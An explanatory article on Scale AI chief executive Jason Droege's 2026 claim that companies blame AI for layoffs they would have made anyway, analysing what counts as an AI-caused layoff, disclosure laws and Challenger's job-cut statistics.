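# The Scale AI chief executive's claim that companies are "washing" layoffs with AI

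## What did Scale AI's chief executive say about AI and layoffs?

In April 2026 Jason Droege, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, accused companies of "washing" their layoffs with AI, which means blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway or overstating its part in them. He also said that AI would bring no employment "apocalypse". Either claim could be right without the other, since the first is about managers' motives and the second is about the future of work.

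Two weeks before Droege's remarks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that AI was a scapegoat, the "silver bullet excuse" for job cuts at overstaffed companies, as Angelo reported in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (2026). The market research firm Forrester had also recently begun to use the term "AI-washing", according to Fortune (2026). Forrester applied the term both to companies that vaguely cite AI to justify cuts with other causes, which was Droege's complaint, and to companies that cut jobs before the savings managers expect from AI have arrived.

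In April, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced that it would lay off about 1,000 people, roughly 16% of its workforce, and its chief executive cited AI (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Meta announced cuts of about 10%, almost 8,000 workers, and Microsoft announced early retirement packages for about 7% of its US staff. In *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami*, Riemer (2026) asked whether AI was really to blame.

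### The interview of 16 April 2026

Droege made his accusation at Semafor World Economy, a Washington conference full of people who decide on layoffs. The news organisation Semafor, which ran the event, billed it as the largest gathering of chief executives in the US. The listed speakers included the heads of Verizon, Hilton and JetBlue, as well as thirteen US senators.

The main account is a short Semafor article from the same day, *Scale’s CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026). It quotes only fragments of Droege's accusation: "washing the layoffs", "right-sizing" (which he called ordinary) and "apocalypse". Most of the claim comes from the reporter's summary, in which AI is merely the "excuse" for "a lot of" the layoffs that appear to be about it, and "theater" comes from the headline.

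Droege himself used the term "right-sizing," a manager's word for cutting staff to the number a company thinks it needs, for instance after hiring too many. It implies that the old number was a mistake and that the company would have made the cut with or without AI.

In Semafor's article, Droege names no company and gives no figure for how many layoffs he had in mind. The phrase "a lot of" is Semafor's. Semafor's round-up that afternoon, *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026), changed the wording to "many companies" and said they were "only" using the technology as an excuse. A further report, whose opening lines appear in Ground News' *Employment 'Apocalypse' Fears Are Overblown, Scale AI CEO Says*, narrowed the claim to the leaders of other tech companies and put "excuse" in quotation marks, as though Droege had said it. The claim is so loose that examples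 of layoffs in which AI really did take over the work cannot refute it alone, but it is possible to test whether washing is common.

Droege gave three reasons for his calmer view of the future. The first was that AI tools would make companies more competitive, and those companies would "put pressure on less competitive companies". He expected this ordinary competition to change work, as happens with every technology.

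The second reason, about adapting, has been reported in two ways. In Semafor's version, he warns firms that if your business does not use AI, "your livelihood could be at risk, but that's because you didn't adapt", and not because of something outside our control. A Benzinga story, which JBizNews reposted as *Employment 'Apocalypse' Fears Are Overblown, Scale AI CEO Says*, has him blaming employees for failing to learn the technology. The business reading is better supported, although the quoted words alone could mean either and "livelihood" even suggests a person. Semafor introduced the quote with a condition about "your business", the remark just before it was about companies competing, and Benzinga's writer credited Semafor and offered no additional quotation.

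It is also the more awkward reading for Droege. Employees of a firm that fails to adapt did not make that decision, so they lose their jobs for reasons outside their control. Their employer would probably blame falling sales, so nobody would count the cut as an AI layoff. Droege's picture of competition therefore allows for AI to cause job losses indirectly, even if every company that blames AI for a layoff is washing.

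His third reason was that AI is still too unreliable for some of the most important decisions. He granted that humans make mistakes all the time, but said some mistakes are expensive, such as a financial decision that leaves someone paying an extra $200,000 a year in tax. He said a human adviser reviewing the decision would easily spot the error. Customers often ask Scale for automation to save money, he said, but "there's a lot of problems that the technology's not mature enough to solve" reliably and safely, and Scale steers customers away from those.

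Of the three points, only the one about reliability supports both the accusation and the prediction. If AI cannot yet do a job, an employer who says that AI has replaced the person doing it is exaggerating. But Droege was talking about important decisions, and many office jobs involve few of them. He was also talking about AI as it stood in April 2026, so it is unclear how long the point will hold. Senator Mark Warner, who was on the same programme, was more alarmed. He called the pace of AI a "hair on fire" moment and said that chief executives were publicly downplaying the cuts they had in mind.

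### Scale AI and its interim chief

Scale AI turned ten in May 2026. It started by labelling data for self-driving cars, which means having people mark up examples for a model to learn from, and later supplied data to the makers of generative AI models. The work has become more skilled over time. By September 2025, Scale drew on hundreds of thousands of contributors, about 60% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree and 15% a doctorate, according to *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview Droege gave to the talk show TBPN. Much of the contributors' work is showing how an experienced professional in their field reasons.

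Its newer business builds AI applications for large companies and governments, including a recent tool for the law firm Simpson Thacher. When an investment firm raises a new fund, its investors may negotiate several hundred agreements known as side letters, and Simpson Thacher's junior lawyers search old deals by hand for the right clause to adapt. According to Scale AI's *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026), the tool helps them draft, review and track those letters in one place.

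In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a "superintelligence" team, as O'Brien reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). Droege, until then Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. According to *First interview with Scale AI's CEO*, from Lenny's Newsletter, he had co-founded Scour with Travis Kalanick and later built Uber Eats from an idea into a very large business. Scale AI published his first letter in the job, in which he insisted that Scale was still "unequivocally, an independent company".

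Scale's business held up better than many had expected. By early 2026 its revenue was running at a billion dollars a year, according to Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*. On 30 July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, to replace Droege as chief executive from 10 August, as Dina reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026). By then the company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*. So when Droege spoke in Washington, he represented a company whose future depended on getting other organisations to use AI.

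### What he said before and after

He had held much the same opinion for at least seven months. In the TBPN interview of 5 September 2025, he called AI overhyped as a near-term threat to jobs in large companies. According to TBPN Digest, he said customers had expected models to "pop out of the box", but found that AI inside a complex organisation needs a great deal of work on data, changes in how people do their jobs, and the time of senior staff. Nobody had budgeted for these. For example, if an accounting firm wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, someone has to decide whether it should follow the judgement of a junior accountant, the finance chief or the compliance department. Only the most senior people can settle that, so they end up doing training work that they had meant to delegate.

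This is a better argument than the remark about tax bills. It explains why a company's headcount might not change for some time even with a capable model, since the organisation causes the delay as much as the software does. However, the argument only addresses how quickly headcount changes, and the eventual change could still be large.

At a Washington summit the same month, Droege said many business leaders thought they only had to "drop a model in" to see quick results and start cutting staff. He called that "preposterous" for now, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*.

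In May 2026, a few weeks after the Semafor interview, Droege told Axios that AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, the military and government. He had just sent Scale's 1,300 or so employees a memo entitled "The Reliability Race". Customers had told him they were reluctant to adopt products that might work beautifully most of the time and then make a huge mistake. He saw this as "an opportunity to bridge this gap between expectations and reality". In the memo, he argued that reliability "depends on human intelligence", particularly that of the engineers Scale sends to work with its customers. Scale thus charges customers to fix the same shortcoming that Droege had cited in Washington as a reason not to fear for jobs.

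### Scale's own layoffs

Droege had right-sized his own company. In July 2025, about a month after the Meta deal, he announced that Scale would lay off roughly 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff, and part ways with 500 contractors around the world. "We ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year," he wrote in a memo to staff, quoted in GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025). He also complained of too many layers and too much bureaucracy. The generative AI division went from 16 teams to five, and Scale planned to hire again later that year for its business and government work.

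He did not blame AI for the layoffs, though few companies could have done so more plausibly. To his credit, this matched what he later asked of others. But the memo does not fully explain the layoffs. Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees* quotes a longer extract, which adds that "shifts in market demand" had made the company re-examine its plans. Fortune (2025) had reported in June that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, though OpenAI said it had begun to do so before Meta bought its stake. Google was also reportedly pulling back because of the Meta deal. The memo openly acknowledged that Scale had hired too fast but referred only vaguely to its loss of customers. An employer can give a true reason for a layoff and still leave out others, so the reasons companies state are weak evidence, whether or not they mention AI.

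Scale cut jobs again in early December 2026, under deSouza, dismissing dozens of people from the team that refines and evaluates models for the leading AI labs. In a statement that also did not blame AI, a spokesperson said Scale was restructuring to serve customers' "evolving needs", according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, which credits Business Insider with the news.

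### His vantage point and his interests

Droege saw closely how AI performed in large organisations, because his company's engineers installed it there and his customers told him where it failed. He is therefore a good source on what the technology could do in early 2026, but a much weaker one on why other companies dismissed people, which depends on what their managers knew and intended. Nothing in Semafor's account suggests that any customer had admitted to him that AI was a pretext for layoffs.

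Droege also had reasons to play down the threat to jobs. Scale sells AI, which is easier when employees, voters and governments are not afraid of it. The reassurance is part of the company's sales message. In November 2026 a new recruit, Yazbeck, wrote in *Why I Joined Scale* (2026) that in healthcare "the goal isn't to replace the people doing this work". Another reason was Meta, Scale's largest investor, which was cutting thousands of jobs that April while spending very heavily on AI. Its head of personnel said the cuts would help to offset its other investments. Droege named no company, and so avoided having to say what he thought of Meta's cuts.

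But a seller of AI can also gain from the claim that AI is replacing workers. A company that says it has replaced a thousand people with software is advertising the software, and Droege himself says customers come to Scale looking for savings. Telling a hall of potential buyers that AI is not ready for much of what they want is unlikely to oversell it, even if Scale hopes to be paid for making it ready. Since he could gain from either claim, his interests are a poor guide to whether he was right.

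His own earlier remarks are a bigger problem for the claim. In September 2025 he described business leaders who believed they could drop in a model and start cutting jobs. Such leaders are mistaken about the technology, but they are not using it as an excuse, because they would have kept their workers if they had not believed AI could do the work. In April 2026 he spoke only of companies that wanted to shrink anyway. From outside, the two kinds of layoff can look identical, because both can come with the same press release and no working AI system.

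## When is a layoff caused by AI?

The phrase "AI washing" is older than the complaint about layoffs, and it used to describe exaggerated claims about AI in software, which are easier to check. The research firm Gartner (2017) accused software vendors of "AI washing" because they were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". Gartner compared this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. More than 1,000 vendors already called themselves AI vendors or advertised AI in their products, and Gartner thought the confusion was making customers delay purchases.

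Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made the same comparison. "One shouldn't greenwash and one shouldn't AI wash," he told a conference in December 2023, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Three months later the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed for years that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's head of enforcement also warned listed companies to be careful about what they told investors of their "AI adoption". A company that tells investors it has replaced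 a thousand employees with AI seems to be making a claim about its AI adoption.

By late 2025 analysts were applying the term "AI washing" to layoffs, as in Forrester's *Predictions 2026*. The firm's January 2026 forecast, summarised in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, defined it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". According to a New York Times article, reprinted as the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), people had mostly used the term for companies that claimed to use AI when they did not, but had lately applied it to companies that stressed AI in explaining layoffs "when the picture may be more complex".

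The accusation of AI washing became much harder to prove when people began applying it to layoffs. An investigator could check whether Delphia had the machine learning it advertised. To check a company's claim that AI caused a layoff, an investigator would have to know what the company would have done without AI.

In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a television interviewer at a summit in India that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", and that there was also "real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he did not know the percentage of each. He expected the displacement to become noticeable within a few years, and new kinds of jobs to appear. His statement fits almost any split between washing and displacement, so it is weak evidence of how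 common either is, but "would otherwise do" is a good start on a definition.

### The counterfactual test

AI did not cause a layoff if the same jobs would have been cut at about the same time without it. If a firm would have cut 200 people anyway, but from sales instead of customer support, AI determined who lost their jobs but not how many. AI made little difference if it brought the cut forward by a month, but a large one if it brought the cut forward by five years.

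If AI had not existed, companies would have had no AI software, but they also would not have spent money on AI, faced competition from AI products, or had managers with expectations of what AI would do. AI can therefore cause a layoff even at a company that has no working AI system, so whether AI now does the dismissed employees' work is a separate question that needs its own answer.

People use "AI layoff" for at least six different things, and the two questions give different answers for them.

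| Kind of cut | What happens | Is "caused by AI" true? | Is "AI is doing the work" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | AI takes over tasks, and the firm dismisses the people who did them | Yes | Yes |
| Anticipatory cut | Managers dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work later | Yes | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| Budget shift | The firm dismisses people to free money for AI | Yes, if it would otherwise have kept them | No |
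| Loss of customers | Customers move to AI products, and the firm shrinks | Yes | Yes, but outside the firm |
| Reorganisation around AI | The firm changes its products or structure because of AI and drops roles that no longer fit | Yes, if the change is real | Mostly no |
| Pretext | The firm would have made the cut anyway and blames AI | No | No |

Most people imagine substitution when they hear that AI took someone's job. The chief executive of Salesforce, a software company, claimed substitution when he said he had cut 4,000 workers because he needed "less heads", as The Daily Upside reported.

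In an anticipatory cut, the work is still there and AI is not yet doing it. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton business school, told the Times that one reason to be sceptical was that companies were announcing that AI would take over jobs, "But it hasn't happened yet". That is a good reason to doubt that AI is doing the work, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI caused the cut, because managers act on what they expect. Forrester's definition can count such a cut as washing, while the counterfactual test counts it as caused by AI if managers made it only because they expected AI to do the work. People who agree on every fact about a company can therefore still disagree about whether it is washing.

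A firm may cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Most analysts believed that Amazon was cutting jobs to fund AI investments such as data centres, according to the Oman Observer reprint. AI caused such layoffs if the firm would have kept its staff without that spending, but not if shareholders would have demanded the same savings for dividends.

AI can also cause layoffs by drawing away a company's customers. This is easy to overlook because the company may not use AI at all. The education company Chegg cut 45% of its workforce after what it called the "new realities of AI" reduced its traffic and revenue. An accountant at a company like that can lose a job to AI even if AI hasn't taken over any of the accounting. Droege also describes firms that fail to adapt and then lose out to competitors. Layoffs at those firms count too if AI gives the competitors their advantage.

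Reorganisation is the vaguest of the six. Monday.com, which makes work-management software, announced more than 600 job cuts, a fifth of its staff, for an "AI-driven growth strategy". Yet its co-chief executive wrote that the decision "was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI", as McEachran (2026) reported in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*. Both statements can be true, but by 2026 a manager could describe almost any restructuring as a reorganisation around AI, so outsiders have little to check.

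A pretext fails both questions, and it is what Droege accused companies of when he spoke of "right-sizing".

### One layoff, three percentages

Most large layoffs probably have several of these causes. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people cuts 200 jobs. Of those cuts, 120 correct for hiring too many people a few years ago, 50 free up money for AI software and computing, and 30 eliminate jobs whose tasks an AI system has already taken over. In its press release, the firm attributes all 200 cuts to AI.

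If "caused by AI" means that AI is doing the work, AI caused 30 of the 200 layoffs, or 15%. If it means that the jobs would have survived without AI, the 50 budget cuts also count, and the share is 80 of 200, or 40%. The firm claimed 100%. As a share of the original workforce, AI caused 3% of employees to lose their jobs under the first definition and 8% under the second, while a reader of the press release would think the figure was 20%.

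Suppose there are a hundred such firms. Their press releases will add up to 20,000 AI layoffs. A sceptic can point out that AI is not doing the work in 85% of those cases, and someone worried about AI can point out that 8,000 people would still have jobs if AI did not exist, and both will be right.

The 40% is also less certain than the 15%. An auditor could confirm the 30 substituted jobs by watching the AI system work. The 50 jobs cut for budget reasons count only if the firm would not have found another reason to save the same money, and nobody can observe that directly.

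### How lawmakers have drawn the line

Legislators who want companies to report AI layoffs have had to choose among these meanings. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act already requires larger US employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff. In September 2026, California passed a law that adds AI to its own version of this requirement, starting in July 2027. The law applies to layoffs "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation "replacing or automating employment positions", according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

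The bill's wording changed several times. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an early draft covered positions eliminated "in whole or primarily" because of AI. By June the text covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI, which would have exempted almost any employer with a second reason to cut jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed amendments with the wider phrase.

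The invented firm might still avoid reporting. Its 50 budget cuts would not seem to count, because spending on AI does not automate anyone's job. It could then argue to the state that 30 jobs out of 200 are not a "substantial part" of the layoff, and a court might accept this even if the firm had told investors that AI explained the whole layoff. Cuts made in anticipation of automation may count, since employers must list the job functions that "will be automated", which could cover automation that has not happened yet.

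A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would avoid part of this problem by counting people instead of layoffs. Under U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report each quarter how many people they had laid off "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating those people's functions. The invented firm would report 30, along with any vacancies it had left unfilled for the same reason and anyone it had hired because of AI.

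New York's question is much looser. Since March 2025 the state has asked employers who file a WARN notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and the invented firm should clearly answer yes. In the first year more than 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Either AI played almost no part in those layoffs or employers did not report it. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb blamed the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer. Until that changes, he said, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The unchecked boxes are therefore poor evidence of AI's role in layoffs, but they do suggest that companies are less willing to cite AI on an official form than in a press release.

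### Hard cases

Sometimes a layoff has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the 30 employees whose tasks AI took over all served one client, and the client left in the same week. They would have lost their jobs without AI, and they would also have lost them if the client had stayed, so under the counterfactual test the layoff seems to have no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a known weakness of counterfactual tests. The sensible answer is that both were causes, and that a firm which mentions only AI has left one out. Later events may help to separate them. If the client comes back and the firm still does not rehire, AI is keeping the jobs from returning.

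AI may also let a firm make a cut it had long wanted. Many managers would like a smaller payroll in any year. If an AI system lets them run a support desk with half the staff, AI caused the layoff, even if they had wanted it for years, because wanting it had not been enough to make it happen.

But AI can also contribute to a layoff by giving managers an excuse. A board might refuse a cut in 2024 because it would look like weakness, then approve the same cut in 2026 because the chief executive could present it as an AI strategy. Without AI those jobs would have survived, so the layoff passes the counterfactual test. Yet it is a clear case of washing, because the excuse made the cut possible. The test should therefore count AI as a cause if its abilities (real or expected), its cost or its competition moved the managers to act, but not if talking about AI merely helped them persuade other people.

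Some managers sincerely believe that AI can do the work and are wrong. For example, a firm dismisses its translators, finds that the software makes too many mistakes, and hires translators again six months later. AI caused the layoff in the sense that the managers' belief about AI led to it. The managers were mistaken when they said that AI could do the work, but they were not lying.

This is an error rather than deception or exaggeration. A company deceives when its managers blame AI knowing that it was not the reason. It exaggerates when AI had some part and the company claims a larger one, as the invented firm did. Carelessness falls between error and deception, as when managers announce that AI will replace a department without testing it there. Securities law has a similar scale. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), Gensler noted that many of the main anti-fraud provisions require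 intent or at least negligence, and that companies should have a "reasonable basis" for claims about their prospects. A manager who had run a serious trial would have such a basis even if the system later failed, but one who had only watched a sales demonstration probably would not.

J. P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst, has asked companies that announce AI layoffs whether they have a mature AI system running that could replace the people affected. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. If that is right, substitution explains few of these layoffs. Gownder's figure is strong evidence that AI is not yet doing the work, but much weaker evidence that companies are using it as a pretext, because a company would also have to answer no if it had cut jobs in anticipation of AI, to shift its budget or by honest mistake.

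### What would confirm or refute Droege's charge

On a loose reading, Droege was saying that many companies overstate AI's role in their layoffs. This would be fairly easy to confirm by finding many companies where AI accounts for fewer of the lost jobs than the announcement implied. California's notices may allow that comparison from July 2027, because employers will have to list the functions they are automating. Refuting this reading would require showing that most companies that blame AI describe its role about correctly.

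The strict reading, which is closer to Droege's words, is that many companies wanted to shrink anyway and knowingly used AI as an excuse. A company's lack of an AI system is not enough to show this. Better evidence would be plans for the cuts that predate any interest in AI, or admissions by the managers who made the cuts. His claim would also be stronger if the cuts fell mainly on teams that had grown too fast, whether or not AI could do their work, or if similar companies that never mentioned AI cut just as deeply. The comparison with similar companies comes closest to observing what would have happened without AI.

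Two kinds of evidence could count against the strict reading. The first is an AI system that does the dismissed employees' tasks while the firm produces as much as before. The second is an AI budget that rose by about as much as the payroll fell, in a firm that had otherwise shown no sign of wanting to save money. The second kind would not count against the loose reading if the firm had claimed that AI was doing the work.

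Rehiring is harder to interpret. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs coming back offshore or at lower wages. If that happens, it will weaken the claim that AI could do the work. It will also give little support to Droege's explanation that companies were right-sizing, because a company with more people than it needed should have no reason to replace them.

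## How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

From January to November 2026, US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The count is by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. A company cannot be "washing" its layoffs with AI if it never mentions AI, so the count is a rough upper limit on the announced cuts that Droege's accusation could cover. Challenger records the reasons employers give without verifying them, so the count does not show how many of the cuts AI caused.

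### How Challenger compiles the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by industry, state and reason. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger also uses companies' own documents. Most of the technology industry's cuts in the firm's *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) came from a reduction at the computer maker Dell, which Challenger took from Dell's annual filing.

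Challenger's March report lists 21 reasons for the job cuts announced in the first quarter. The cuts listed under each reason add up to the quarter's total of 217,362, so Challenger counts each cut under only one reason, even if the employer had several.

The invented firm described earlier cut 200 jobs, 30 of which AI had taken over, but its press release attributed all the cuts to AI. The AI count would therefore presumably include all 200. If the firm had blamed a weak economy instead, the count would include none of them, not even the 30 that AI had taken over. The count can therefore be too high because employers exaggerate AI's role or too low because they don't mention it.

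Challenger has to use its judgement when an employer is vague. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two examples. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut the jobs of 12 nurses who did utilization review (checking whether patients' care is necessary) after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, a claim hospital leaders called "misleading". Challenger put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using.

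If the union is right, AI replaced the nurses, while Visa was mostly describing what AI would do later. Yet the count of AI layoffs includes Visa's cuts and not the nurses' jobs. That is reasonable for a count based on the reasons employers give, but it means the count partly measures how openly employers talk about AI.

Employers have become much more open about blaming AI for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put 20,219 cuts from 2025 in the "possibly AI" category. In the first seven months of 2026, the firm put only 12 cuts there, all of them nurses' jobs. Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, said in August that companies' messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". Some of the rise in AI-attributed layoffs therefore reflects a change in what employers are willing to say. The count for the first 11 months of 2026 is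 2.6 times the figure for all of 2025, but only 1.9 times if the "possibly AI" cuts from 2025 are included.

An announced cut can also mean eliminating an open position or withdrawing a plan to hire, rather than a layoff, and some cuts never happen because circumstances change, as CME Group explains. Challenger's total includes early retirements too. When an employer announces cuts spread over several years, Challenger records the announced figure immediately.

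### The monthly figures

In 2025 employers blamed AI for 54,836 of the 1,206,374 job cuts they announced, or 5%. The share rose quickly in the spring of 2026, fell sharply after July and jumped again in November.

| 2026 | Announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
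| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI figures for January and February, June, and August and September come from subtracting one of Challenger's running totals from another.

When Droege spoke on 16 April, the latest available figure was for March. AI had just become the most common reason for job cuts that month, but it ranked only fifth for the quarter, behind market conditions, restructuring, closings and lost contracts. AI-attributed cuts peaked in May at the highest monthly total since Challenger began tracking them in 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Droege was therefore speaking early in the rise, before most of the cuts in the table.

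Challenger's totals for AI-attributed cuts since 2023 do not all agree. The firm gave 71,825 up to the end of 2025 and 27,645 for the first quarter of 2026, which makes 99,470, but its March report gave 107,094. The difference, 7,624, matches AI's 7% share of January's announced cuts, so Challenger seems to have counted January twice. The mistake only raised AI's share of all cuts since 2023 from 3.4% to 3.7%, and the firm had corrected it by its July report. The total that Human Resources Director gives from the November report, 214,218, is the sum of 71,825 and 142,393.

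### How a few companies move the count

In January 2026 UPS announced 30,000 job cuts after ending its work for Amazon, and Amazon announced 16,000 as it restructured its layers of management, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*. Together they made up 42% of the cuts announced that month. Employers blamed AI for about 7,600 cuts in January, so Challenger must have attributed at least half of Amazon's cuts to another reason. If it had attributed them all to AI, that one decision could have raised AI's share for the month from 7% to about 22%.

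The 2025 count was just as uneven from month to month. Fortune (2025) reported that employers had blamed AI for 48,414 cuts by the end of October, 31,039 of them in October. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reports that Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that month. By December, the monthly AI count had fallen to 142.

In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said that it planned to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the consumer-products cuts,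 and may also account for most of the cuts attributed to AI that month. If so, much of the rise in AI-attributed cuts, from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, comes from a plan that would eliminate jobs gradually over four years and might not be carried out.

Andy Challenger thought it was also new that the employers citing AI in November were "consumer product makers and insurers, not just technology companies", and that they were tying it to long-term plans. Until then, AI-attributed layoffs had been mostly in technology. By July 2026, his firm had recorded only one AI-attributed cut in health care since it began tracking AI as a reason for layoffs, of 39 jobs at a telehealth company in California.

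### Blaming AI more while cutting less

Total announced job cuts fell by 41% between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%. This appears to be good evidence for Droege's claim, because the total should have risen if AI were causing layoffs on top of those from other causes.

But most of the fall comes from the federal government, which announced huge cuts in early 2025. Outside the government sector, announced cuts fell by about 22%. This could be because business improved for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, AI might still have caused many layoffs, and announced cuts would have fallen further without it.

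From January to October 2026, technology companies announced about 30,000 more job cuts than in the same months of 2025, and financial technology companies announced perhaps 10,000 more. Over the same period, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 73,000 in all industries. Those cuts were mostly in technology, so many of them probably replaced cuts that the industry had explained in other ways a year earlier.

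That is what would happen if companies had kept right-sizing and changed their explanation. Andy Challenger gave this idea some support in the December 2025 report, saying that "over-hiring over the last decade" had combined with the move to AI to create a wave of job losses in technology. But companies may instead have finished correcting their overhiring in 2025 and begun cutting jobs because of AI in 2026. The figures look the same either way, because Challenger does not publish what each company would have done without AI, and probably nobody outside the company knows.

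### Under 1% of all layoffs

Most layoffs never appear in Challenger's count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026), based on a monthly survey of employers, estimates layoffs and discharges at roughly 1.6 million a month, which is 17.6 million over 11 months. The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts equal about 0.8% of that. Even in May, the record month, they equaled only about 2.4% of a normal month's layoffs and discharges.

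This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is not a true percentage because the two sources count different things. The government asks employers how many people they dismissed in a month for any reason, including misconduct and the end of a seasonal job. Challenger counts the job cuts employers say they plan, including vacancies they will not fill and retirements they hope to encourage. Some jobs in Challenger's count will therefore never appear in the government's figures, and others will appear years later.

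Announced cuts and actual layoffs can also move in opposite directions. In the first ten months of 2025, announced cuts rose by 65% to more than a million, while actual layoffs stayed low at least until mid-September, the last point official data covered before a government shutdown interrupted them, according to Carrier Management (2025). In late 2026, announced cuts jumped by 71% in November, while new claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

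AI's true share of layoffs could be lower than 0.8% if many employers were washing, or higher if AI caused many layoffs that nobody announced. Most layoffs are not announced. The cuts in Challenger's count, for all reasons combined, are equal to only about 4% of layoffs and discharges. A small accounting firm that lets two bookkeepers go after buying an AI system, for example, would not announce it. But AI's 21% share of the cuts in Challenger's count can't be assumed to hold for unannounced layoffs, because the count leans heavily towards technology companies, which made up 26% of the 2026 total and are the quickest to adopt AI and to talk about it.

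The comparison mildly supports Droege's claim that there would be no employment "apocalypse". Even if every layoff attributed to AI were really caused by it, AI would have been a minor cause of the job losses employers announced in 2026. In Human Resources Director's October article *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market firm Lightcast, said of stories about AI replacing workers en masse that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". This evidence is a weak guide to later years, especially since the number of layoffs attributed to AI can more than double from one year to the next.

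Even if every employer that blamed AI for layoffs were lying, fewer than one layoff in a hundred would have a different explanation. Washing would matter more in technology, where AI is the reason that employees, investors and students hear most often.

### Andy Challenger's own reading

Andy Challenger, whose firm reports the figures, does not think AI is doing the work of everyone whose layoff employers blame on it. In the March report he said that "companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". He thought AI was replacing roles at technology companies, where it can write code. In other industries, he said, it could not replace jobs completely but was still "costing jobs". A month later, according to CME Group (2026), he said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

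This is a budget shift, which fits neither Droege's account nor the common fear that AI will replace workers. If a company would have kept its staff had it not been spending on AI, Droege's strict charge against it would be false. His looser charge would still hold if the company had let people believe that AI was taking over the work.

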